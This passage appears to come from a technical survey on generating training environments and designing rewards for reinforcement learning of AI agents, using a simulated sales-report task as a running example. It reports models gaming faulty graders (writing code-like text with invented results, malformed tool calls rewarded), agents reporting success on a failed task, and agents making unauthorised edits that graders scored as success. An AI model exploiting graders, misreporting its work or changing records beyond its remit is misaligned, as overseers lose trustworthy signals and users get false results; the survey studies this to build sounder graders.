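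This method's weakness is that it can produce sequences of calls that are possible but that nobody would ever want. *Agent-World* reduces the problem by weighting the links between tools: 3 if one tool strictly needs the other's output, 2 if it can use that output but has other options, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. The random walk favours the heavier links, and a language model removes pointless steps. Agent-World is less strict about the tools themselves and keeps any that pass more than half of their tests.

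Agent World Model works in the opposite direction, writing the request first and then building the world from it. Its requests are more likely to resemble what people ask for, but they aren't guaranteed to have a solution, as the impossible tasks show.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts with the solution. A language model first writes a blueprint that sets out the facts needed for the answer, where the agent can find them, and what the grader will check. The system then builds the environment and words the request. In the paper's main example, a purchasing manager asks whether "our APAC vendors" are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that this means on-time deliveries by metals suppliers, find 96 relevant records, calculate that 78 arrived on time (81.25%), and look up the required rate of 90%. The blueprint also includes traps: a second policy gives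 85% for a different measure, 12 records carry a retired product label, and the delivery log shows only 50 rows at a time.

AutoGym computes the correct answer from the finished environment, because the environment may differ from the plan. It then checks that the traps don't change the answer, and repairs tasks that fail. In one batch of 350 candidates, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.30 on 57% of the tasks before repair. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% were that hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 109, so nearly half of the apparent difficulty came from defects. A developer who kept only the hardest generated tasks would therefore collect many broken ones.

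The best method depends on what the developer already has. Breaking a system is the most dependable method when good tests exist, but it mostly teaches repair. Graph walks suit a developer who has many tools but no data. A blueprint takes more planning, but works best for tasks like the sales report, which are hard because facts are hidden and records conflict.

### Endless Terminals from start to finish

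*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage of one pipeline for producing tasks, from the first prompt to the trained agent. In these tasks, the agent types commands in a terminal to manage files, read logs or process data.

1. A language model writes a task from a randomly chosen category, complexity level and situation, such as an engineer searching through logs. It also writes down the exact file contents and expected results, which the agent never sees.
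2. The model writes a container, an isolated computer system with the right files in it, and tests of the starting state. If the tests fail, the model gets the errors back and tries again, up to three rounds.
3. The model writes tests of the finished work. The pipeline confirms that they fail in the starting state, since otherwise an agent could succeed by doing nothing.
4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

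The last step removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. o3 solved roughly half of these in all 16 attempts.

The team then trained three small models with PPO, using a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. One model had first been trained on 15,000 rollouts from a stronger model. The team tested all three on new tasks from the same pipeline and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-written benchmark.

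| Model | Warm start | Pipeline's own tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B improved fivefold on the pipeline's own tasks but solved only about one more of the 89 human-written tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qwen3-8B, which had a warm start, solved about five more. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* takes this as evidence that a warm start helps the training transfer. That may be right, but Qwen3-8B is also newer and slightly larger. A fair test would train the same model with and without the warm start.

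The best model got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% of the benchmark tasks it never solved. It solved no mathematics or machine learning tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues think the pipeline may not have covered those areas well enough. They also say their tasks resemble programming contests more than the vague requests people make.

The o3 filter also limits how difficult the collection can be, because it removes tasks that are merely too hard for o3 along with impossible ones. Using a stronger model raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Later collections are larger. *SETA* (2026), for example, offers more than 4,500 terminal environments and adjusts difficulty as it generates new environments from existing ones.

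### What more environments buy

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to add training data: more rollouts, more tasks within one world, and more environments, which it defines by their rules. For the sales agent, these would be more attempts at the October report, reports for other months, and other companies with different tools and accounting rules. The paper argues that only new environments teach an agent to cope when the rules change.

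Wang and colleagues trained a small model in 10, 100 and 526 environments. Training in 10 made the model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Performance improved greatly with 100 environments and further with 526. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, whereas *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes it as flattening. The latter paper reports the same flattening for Agent-World, where average performance in four domains roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off.

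With the number of training rollouts fixed at 700, Yang and colleagues found that performance kept rising as they added repositories, but only roughly with the logarithm of their number, so each extra repository helped less. On such a curve, going from 500 repositories to 1,000 would help only as much as going from 10 to 20.

Echoverse argues for improving environments before adding more. Pandya and colleagues call a world deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require and each workflow leaves a result in the database that a grader can check. A booking site that can't record the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has, but a site doesn't need gift cards to be deep unless a task uses them.

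Models were trained in shallow and deep versions of the same domains, then tested on real websites. Training in the shallow versions lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%. Training in the deep versions raised it from 80% to 85% in one comparison and from 48% to 65% in another. The test had 100 tasks, so a five-point change could easily be chance. The 17-point gain is the best evidence here that depth helps.

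With Echoverse, developers also use the agent's failures to decide what to build. If an agent keeps failing at one kind of control, such as a date picker, they can build a small world that presents the control in many forms. In the team's tests, the skills learned this way carried over to unfamiliar controls and to the open web. Other failures come from defects in the environment itself. Repairing one environment raised the score of the model trained in it from 16.2% to 38.5%. These comparisons used supervised training, but a separate reinforcement-learning run in five of the worlds raised the score on unseen tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

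The number of environments still matters. Pandya and colleagues found that new environments kept helping after extra rollouts had stopped. It makes sense to repair the agent's existing environments first, then build new ones that target its known failures, and then add variety. Several recent methods repeat this cycle during training. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a line of work that keeps changing the environments so they stay near the limit of the agent's ability.

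### Prices and quality control

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published the most detailed public account of what laboratories pay for environments and tasks. Most of the prices their interviewees gave were between $200 and $2,000 per task, but rare software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five.

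The interviewees had more trouble with quality than with finding experts. Managers have to keep contractors motivated and check that they aren't passing off a language model's work as their own. A researcher at one laboratory complained that most people use AI to make buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. One founder said that writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field and skill in prompting more than a background in machine learning.

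In its later figures, from September 2026, *AutoGym* estimates that generating a task with a mid-priced model costs $2 to $5, compared with $500 to $1,000 for expert work. Noronha and colleagues made both estimates themselves and left out the cost of having people inspect every task they kept.

Generating tasks also saves less than it seems to, because training on a task costs more than writing it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task. At that rate, an expert's $1,000 task costs $3,400 to build and use, and a generated $5 task costs $2,405. The cost per useful task would be the same if all the expert tasks were sound and the agent learned nothing from 29% of the generated ones, so the money saved on writing tasks is well spent on checking them.

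### Simulated users

Many tasks involve a person who answers questions or changes their mind. Training needs far more conversations than people could supply, so developers usually have another language model play the user. In the system by Fang and colleagues, the simulated user receives a goal and talks to the agent until it judges that the agent has met the goal. The team then keeps a rollout for training only if the database ends up in the correct state. For tasks that don't change the database, the agent's tool calls must match the planned ones exactly, so this check also rejects rollouts that reach the right answer with different calls.

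Some simulated users can act as well as talk. In the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent providing phone support may have to ask the user to restart the device, and the user's action changes the environment they share.

A simulated user can make a mistake that the agent is then penalized for. Suppose the sales agent asks whether October's figures should go by order date or delivery date. If the simulated manager invents an answer that contradicts the answer key, an agent that follows instructions gets a zero. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes how another system, AutoForge, leaves such rollouts out of the update. A developer can prevent some of these errors by giving the simulated manager a fixed list of facts and checking its replies against the list. It is harder to notice when the manager volunteers the correct rule at the start, which makes the task easier and keeps the agent from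 learning to ask.

### Overlap with test tasks

Generated tasks can resemble the benchmark later used to test the agent, a problem called contamination, so a high score may reflect familiarity. Most developers take only simple precautions. SWE-smith left out the 12 repositories that SWE-bench uses, and Endless Terminals relied on having generated its tasks before Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that developers rarely measure how close in meaning their tasks are to the test tasks.

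Training environments can resemble a benchmark even if no one copies its tasks. When Fang and colleagues generated databases for the domains of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they closely matched the benchmark's own. Fang and colleagues present this as a sign of quality, but it also means that their generator can produce training environments much like the test. Their agent's gains on τ-bench are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than gains in an unfamiliar domain would be.

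Another possible case is EnvScaler, a collection of 191 environments built from existing sets of tasks. Training on it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 26.4% to 39.4%, ahead of Agent World Model's 33.5%, but lowered the model's BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues, who reported these results, suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. The uneven results fit that explanation, but Wang and colleagues made a competing collection and did not report measuring the overlap.

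### Building the sales-report world

For the sales report, a developer could begin with the layouts of real spreadsheets, the structure of a real order database and the style of real office emails, after removing private information. The developer would then write a blueprint for one task. Suppose the northern office's true October total is $421,000. The office's first email gives $412,000, with two digits swapped, and a later email corrects the figure. The order database adds up to $427,000 because it lists two $3,000 orders twice. An agent that misses the correction will report $412,000, and one that trusts the database will report $427,000. Because each mistake leads to a different wrong total, the developer can tell from the result which one the agent made.

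The office also needs a short policy document stating that later emails replace earlier ones and that duplicate orders don't count. Without it, an agent could defend more than one total.

A language model can then write the emails, fill the database and build the tools. A program recalculates the total from the finished records, and if it doesn't get $421,000, the model has probably added or lost an order. The developer also confirms that the grader rejects the half-filled spreadsheet that the task starts with. Next, a strong model makes 16 attempts. If they all fail, a person who hasn't seen the answer should try the task before the developer discards it, since it may be sound but hard.

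With five regions, twelve months and four kinds of complication (a correction, a missing email, duplicate orders and late deliveries), this office yields 240 tasks. At AutoGym's rates, they would cost between $480 and $1,200 to generate, compared with $120,000 to $240,000 for expert work. But they would all share one company's tools and rules. For variety, the developer should build other companies with different databases, currencies and policies, and keep a few of them out of training for testing. Holding back only some months would test the agent in an office it was trained in.

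## Rewards that a program can compute

Each of the 240 tasks in the simulated sales office needs a grader. A program is usually the best choice when it can do the grading, because it costs almost nothing to run and always gives identical work the same score. However, it checks only what its author thought to include.

### What programs can check

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, which suits a task such as looking up the northern region's October total. It ignores how the agent reached its answer, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. In mathematics, when rule-based graders accepted an answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions,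 they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. Looser matching can make a grader accept wrong answers. The true northern total is $421,000, but a grader that allowed a 2% margin would also accept $427,000, which counts two orders twice.

Software tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so any design that produces the right outputs passes. A developer could test the sales spreadsheet's formulas by changing one regional figure and checking that the company total changes with it. However, code that passes can still fail on inputs nobody chose. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated search found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the known correct solution.

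Most office work leaves changed records instead of an answer or a program, so the grader has to compare the final database and files with a correct version. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, a system that generates business tasks, define the difference between two database states a and b as

DIFF(a, b) = Σ_T |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|

where T runs over the tables and △ picks out the rows that appear in one state but not the other. The agent succeeds if the difference between its final state and the target state is zero. The comparison leaves out automatically assigned identifiers and timestamps, which vary between equally good rollouts.

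Comparing states catches errors missing from the agent's own report. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent whose user wanted automatic email replies switched off. The agent chose the right account and tool, got no error message and reported success. But it had stored text in a field meant for a true-or-false value, and because the software treats any text there as true, the replies stayed on. Only a check of the stored value and its type revealed the failure.

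Grading the end state also lets an agent succeed in many different ways. The sales agent can start with the emails or the orders, or enter a wrong total and correct it later, and still reach the same final spreadsheet. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, doesn't require particular steps and compares the final records with a correct set. For 30 of the tasks it also checks the agent's reply, because the database doesn't record everything the user asked for.

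### Unwanted changes

A grader that checks only the records named in the instruction can reward a rollout that damages other records. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused 20 cases of damage on one task in a business system. In 18 of these, the models didn't change the field named in the goal and edited something else, such as a description or an implementation plan. The system's own grader scored all 18 as successes.

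The strictest remedy is to compare the whole state and allow no unexpected difference. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists the required additions, deletions and updates, and gives zero if anything else changed, however much of the task the agent completed. This rule would fail a sales agent that saved a harmless draft of the memo. *AgentSkiller* (2026) requires the agent to make the correct changes but tolerates extra ones, so it could pass a sales agent that also overwrote September's column.

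A list of permitted changes avoids both problems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the agent's writes with those the user authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and reports unauthorised writes separately from whether the agent met the goal. For the sales report, the list could allow only October's cells, drafts, questions to the manager and the final message.

Even a full comparison of the data at the start and the end misses harm that leaves the final data unchanged. The agent could delete September's column and restore it ten minutes later, after a manager had opened the file. It could also read a confidential salary list without changing anything. A grader can detect these actions only from a log of what the agent did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) therefore also counts destructive commands that failed and any use of passwords or keys the agent happened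 to find. Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged each type of database to confirm that their comparison detected the damage. The developer of the sales office can do the same by altering one September figure and checking that the score falls to zero.

### Testing the grader

Before training, every grader should at least return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a known solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by a Tencent team on agents that operate desktop programs, requires this of every task it uses for reinforcement learning. The test catches graders that reward doing nothing or reject the developer's solution.

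A faulty grader can still pass this test, because the test checks only those two states and nothing in between. A grader that checked only whether someone had sent management a spreadsheet would pass, and so would one that demanded an exact copy of the reference file. The test also misses any mistake that the reference solution and the grader both contain, such as using the wrong date to decide whether an order belongs to October. UI-Mate reduces this risk by having one agent build the office and the reference solution while another writes the grader from the task description.

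The team then stress-tests each grader. It splits the pass-or-fail result into separate results for each requirement, so that it can find the source of an error. One probe turns a correct final state into a plausible but wrong one, which the grader should reject. Another builds a different correct solution, which the grader should accept. Applied to the sales report, the full set of tests might look like this:

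| Final state | Correct score | What a wrong score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched office | 0 | The grader rewards doing nothing |
| Reference report | 1 | The grader rejects the known solution |
| Reference report with $412,000 for the north | 0 | The grader doesn't check the correction |
| Reference report sent to the wrong person | 0 | The grader ignores the recipient |
| Correct totals entered as formulas | 1 | The grader accepts only typed numbers |
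| Correct report with an extra draft saved | 1 | The grader forbids harmless changes |

Real rollouts reveal further problems, such as an application that stores a valid result in an unexpected format. *UI-Mate* sends faulty tasks to a repair loop with a fixed limit. A repair may change the starting state, the reference solution, the grader or, if the goal is ambiguous, the instruction. The repaired task must pass every test again, and the team undoes repairs that fix one problem by making another worse. *WEFT* (2026) first sorts failures by cause and leaves a task unchanged if only the agent was at fault. Otherwise, a developer could keep changing a sound task until it became easy.

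Other graders can help find errors. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a task only if the program, an LLM judge and an agent that inspects the environment agree on all six trial rollouts. The program alone then supplies the reward during training. Many faults are mundane, such as a grader that takes the first number in a response as the answer, or one that treats printed text as proof that a program works (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, 2026).

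People should still inspect a sample of the tasks and their graders. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) generated 7,400 tasks on copies of 149 websites, each with a program to confirm that the task was possible. Four graduate students examined 30 tasks and judged that 90% could be done but only 76% of the graders were correct. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Thirty tasks give only a rough estimate, but an error rate near 24% would matter in training.

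### All or nothing, or partial credit

Suppose the sales report has ten checks: five regional totals, the company total, earlier months unchanged, the memo saved, the report sent to management, and both files attached to the message. Each check scores 1 or 0. An all-or-nothing grader multiplies the ten results, as Wang and colleagues do, so one failure makes the score 0. A partial-credit grader can average them, as WEFT does.

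If the agent gets every figure right but never sends the report, it fails the last two checks. Partial credit gives it 0.8, although management received nothing, and all-or-nothing gives it 0. An agent that misses the correcting email gets both the northern and company totals wrong. If it sends the report, partial credit also gives it 0.8, although management now has false sales figures. An agent that does nothing gets 0.1 because the earlier months are unchanged, so this version of partial credit fails the minimum test.

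A developer can fix this by treating some checks as required conditions:

R = C × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

Here C is 1 if every required condition holds and 0 otherwise, rₖ is the result of check k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If the required conditions are that the report is sent and the earlier months are unchanged, both the unsent report and the untouched office score 0. The developer can give the company total a large weight, so that the report with the false figure loses more than 0.2. Weights can't replace a condition, because if sending the report were worth half the score, an unsent report could still earn the other half.

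Zeng and colleagues' database comparison gives partial credit in another way, by measuring how much of the original difference from the target remains. Suppose finishing the report changes six spreadsheet rows and adds one sent message. Each changed row counts twice, because the old and new versions each appear in only one state, so the starting difference is 13. An agent that fills in all six rows but sends nothing leaves a difference of 1 and scores 1 − 1/13 ≈ 0.92. If it also overwrites one September row, the difference is 3 and the score falls to 0.77. This method penalises damage and gives 0 for doing nothing, but 0.92 is still far too high for a report that was never sent.

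The case for partial credit is that a hard task may otherwise give the agent nothing to learn from. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), 38% of the training tasks would have had identical rewards across rollouts without it. The system gives an unfinished task at most 0.3, multiplied by the share of required actions completed. The effect of this cap under GRPO depends on the group. If no rollout finishes, multiplying every score by 0.3 changes nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The cap matters when some rollouts finish. Consider eight rollouts, of which one finishes, three complete 80% of the work without sending the report, and four achieve nothing:

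| Rollout | Advantage with full partial credit | With the 0.3 cap | With all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | +1.34 | +2.48 | +2.65 |
| 80% done, report not sent | +0.87 | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Nothing done | −0.99 | −0.68 | −0.38 |

Full partial credit strongly reinforces leaving the report unsent. The cap makes that effect almost zero while still ranking useful work above none.

Controlled experiments on programming suggest that partial credit mostly speeds up the start of training. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding a model for the share of tests passed with rewarding it only for passing all of them. Their main model learned faster at first with partial credit, but its final single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same, at 40.9% against 40.6% with all-or-nothing reward. The chance that at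 least one of 16 attempts succeeded was slightly lower with partial credit, at 55.6% against 57.6%. Another model did worse with partial credit on both measures. Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training, did not consistently improve results.

This is probably because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program can pass more tests than a nearly correct one with a small bug. *RefineRL* (2026) gives later tests more weight by squaring the share passed before the first failure, so a program that fails at the ninth of ten tests gets a reward of 0.64 instead of 0.8. Parts of the sales report are more useful on their own than parts of a program, since four correct regional totals still help if the fifth is wrong. Capped partial credit is therefore worth trying on office tasks that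 the agent rarely finishes, but the developer should measure progress by the all-or-nothing score.

### When the grader is wrong

A small error rate can corrupt a large share of the rewards. Suppose 5% of rollouts truly succeed, and the grader accepts all of them along with 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it rewards 50 successes and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 failures. About 49% of the rewarded rollouts are therefore failures. The same grader does much better when the agent succeeds more often:

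| True pass rate | Share of rewarded rollouts that are failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |

If the grader instead rejected half of the successful rollouts but never accepted a failure, it would reward only 25 rollouts, all of them successes. This is better for a warm start, because supervised training would teach the model to imitate any failure a grader accepted.

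Reinforcement learning tolerates grading errors better because it compares rollouts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where errors are random. It defines J as the share of successes that the grader accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. Training improves the model if J is positive, does nothing if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is negative. Experiments in the paper with a small model on Python tasks showed the same turning point. In the example above, J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so training still improves the model even though half the rewards are wrong.

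The errors do weaken the signal. According to the same analysis, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At a 5% pass rate, this gap is 4.6 with a perfect grader. It falls to 3.2 if the grader accepts 5% of failures, and falls by the same amount if the grader instead rejects half of all successes. In groups of eight, rejecting half the successes also raises the share of groups with no reward at all from 66% to 82%.

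In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to program. When they reversed the test results of whole groups of rollouts, the final score stayed within 1 point of the score without added errors with up to 20% of groups affected and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. Reversing a whole group reverses its advantages, so with 20% of groups affected, 80% − 20% = 60% of the signal remains on average. Errors in single rollouts did more harm, and a 10% error rate cut the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. These estimates are uncertain, and they drew new errors each time, whereas a real grader tends to repeat its mistakes.

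If the answer key for one sales task incorrectly lists $427,000, the grader rejects every correct report and accepts those that count the duplicate orders. J is then negative for that task, no matter how accurate the grader is on other tasks. A 5% error rate could mean occasional errors on every task or consistent errors on one task in twenty.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of natural, repeated reward errors. Zhang trained small models on the same programming tasks with either about 3 tests per task or about 105 stricter ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and in the main model about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of that model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The model already made these mistakes before training, and training did not make them more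 common. Zhang also predicted which tasks would cause trouble by running both sets of tests on 16 solutions per task from the untrained model.

Training goes badly wrong when the model can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, so the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with invented results. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that model, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because a rare error can become common once training reinforces it.

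Wrongly rejecting good work usually does less damage. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected correct answers in one format, the model switched to another and caught up. But in one mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi review, correcting wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. And if the sales grader counted a question to the manager as an unwanted change, the agent would learn not to ask.

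Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers and small programs. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of graders for agents. *Maco-RL* (2026) has since described a case from a real training run, without a controlled comparison. Its grader, which relied partly on a language model, gave full marks to a rollout in which the software had rejected 90 badly formed tool calls. Two steps later, such calls appeared in all 256 rollouts of that task type, and the reward collapsed. The team then required evidence from successful tool calls, but the reward collapsed again. Training became stable after the team also ended any rollout at its first badly formed call and gave it zero reward, a rule that a program can enforce exactly.

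## Rewards that rest on judgement

A program can confirm that the northern region's total is $421,000, but not that the covering memo contains what management needs to know. That takes judgement, which the developer has to turn into a number for every memo the agent writes in training. People are too slow and expensive to score them all, so most methods have a model do the scoring and use people's judgements to train or check it.

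### Ways to turn judgement into a score

A reward model, which OpenAI used in its early preference training, learns from people's choices between pairs of memos and gives each new memo a single number. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If memo A scores 1.2 and the other memo 0.4, the reward model predicts that people will prefer memo A about 69% of the time. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Scoring then takes little compute, but the method needs many comparisons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models also tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

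An LLM judge needs no such training. The developer gives a language model the instruction and the memo and asks for a score from 1 to 10. The prompt can also include an expert's reference memo to show the judge what a good answer contains.

A rubric replaces the judge's overall impression with separate yes-or-no items, each with a weight. The reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Alternatively, the judge can read all the items and give one overall score. Adding a middle mark for partly satisfied items works badly. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often with two marks than with three. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that about half of all scores were close to the maximum when its developers tried three marks.

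In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two memos and picks the better one. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, and each memo's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. According to *EvoRS* (2026), this is often steadier than absolute scoring when the candidates differ only slightly, but it takes more compute and is sensitive to the order in which they appear. To counter the order effect, *ArenaRL* (2026) scores every pair in both orders. A win shows only that one memo is better than another, so even a group of eight misleading memos has a winner. The choice of opponent also affects the reward. QUEST's developers first compared their agent's reports with those of a stronger model, but the agent lost nearly every time and the rewards fell towards zero.

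Once the agent is in service, users' reactions can also provide a reward. The manager might click a thumbs-up, rewrite half the memo or ask about a missing figure, and the score could be the share of the text that the manager kept. This reflects actual use, but an unedited memo may only mean the manager was busy. The manager also can't react afresh to eight versions of the same memo, as GRPO requires. Users may also reward flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too agreeable, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had probably contributed. It is safer to use such reactions to check another grader or to collect pairs for a reward model.

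### A rubric for the memo

Suppose October sales fell most in the southern region, and the southern office blames a delayed shipment in an email. Draft A is short and plain. It reports the fall without explaining it and mentions the correction to the northern figure. Draft B is longer and more polished. It attributes the fall to the delayed shipment, but also claims, with no support in the office's records, that customers are moving to a competitor. It leaves out the correction.

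| Item | Weight | Grader | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the finished spreadsheet | 3 | Program | Yes | Yes |
| The first paragraph gives the company total | 1 | Program | Yes | Yes |
| The memo explains the largest regional change with a cause found in the emails | 2 | LLM judge | No | Yes |
| The memo mentions the correction to the northern figure | 1 | LLM judge | Yes | No |
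| The memo gives no cause that the emails and orders fail to support | 2 | LLM judge | Yes | No |
| The memo has at most 400 words | 1 | Program | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **10** | | **0.8** | **0.7** |

If the developer replaces the fifth item with "The memo offers useful insight", a judge could easily award it to Draft B for its confident but invented remark about a competitor, and deny it to Draft A. Draft B would then gain two points for the claim that previously lost it two, and the scores would become 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B.

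The ranking of the memos matters more than the size of the gap between their scores. In a GRPO group with four memos like A and four like B, the higher-scoring kind gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or 0.3. One vague rubric item is therefore enough to train the agent to invent causes.

A developer might look for vague items by checking where several judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges and had a language model rewrite the items that divided them most, without seeing any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. Rewriting can lead judges to share a wrong reading of an item, so people who know the job should check the new wording against real memos.

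### Whether rubrics improve training

Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical questions and testing it on 1,000 others from HealthBench. This benchmark uses rubrics written by doctors to score medical conversations.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
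| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with a rubric written from a reference answer scored 12 points higher than training with a single score, but a reference answer alone accounted for nearly 8 of those points. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may reflect its particular biases. Rubric training also beat the single score on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's biases don't affect the test result, but by a smaller margin. A fixed list of generic items, such as "response is concise", did worse than items written for each question.

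*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of reward for long research reports. Its tournament puts a group's eight reports through knockout rounds, repeats this several times with new pairings, and rewards each report for its wins.

| Reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
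| Rubric items added together | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric items, each normalised within the group | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs compared | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout tournament, repeated three times | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout tournament, repeated four times | 46.3 | 55.0 |

An agent rewarded with a single overall score had lost all its gains by step 1,100. Comparisons did much better, and so did rubric items once the training program put them on a common scale. The differences between the best methods are hard to trust, because each result comes from one training run and repeating the tournament once more moved the score by 6 or 7 points in either direction. The test again used the same judge as training.

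Comparing all pairs also took 88.6 hours of training, while scoring each report separately took 11.5. A rubric is the better starting point for the memo, and the developer can add comparisons once most memos satisfy every item in the rubric.

### Finer scores from the same judge

Judges often give two rollouts the same mark, which leaves GRPO no way to tell them apart. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published a remedy in July. Before a language model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one, whereas their method takes the average:

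score = Σ p(v) × v

where p(v) is the probability of mark v. Suppose a judge gives one memo a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would mark both as 5, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on pairs of rollouts from Terminal-Bench 2.0, one successful and one failed. The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs and the new method on none. The new method ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly at its coarsest setting and 77.5% with a 20-point scale. Averaging 16 judgements instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Splitting the question into three criteria (whether the rollout met the requirements, whether the output was right and whether the logs showed errors) gave 78.3% accuracy, while no single criterion gave more than 76.4%.

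Finer scores also turn some harmless ties into mistakes. On one database task, Kwok and colleagues repeated the judgement 100 times. The ordinary judge preferred the correct rollout 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. The new method, using the 20-point scale, was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Its signal was still stronger overall, since its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 54, compared with 12 for the ordinary judge.

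Using these scores in training produced modest gains. A robot-control model needed 1.8 times fewer steps to reach a given success rate and finished at 76% instead of 69%. A model learning mathematics, which was also rewarded for correct answers, needed about 10% fewer steps. Neither experiment involved writing, so the evidence for using the method on memos is still indirect.

### Combining programs and judges

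In the memo rubric, each item goes to the cheapest grader that can check it reliably. Xiaomi uses the same approach for professional tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on two large models. Agents write yes-or-no items for each task. Code checks fixed properties, such as database values and file formats, and a language model checks open-ended content. The team looks for ambiguous items by repeating judgements and comparing different judges.

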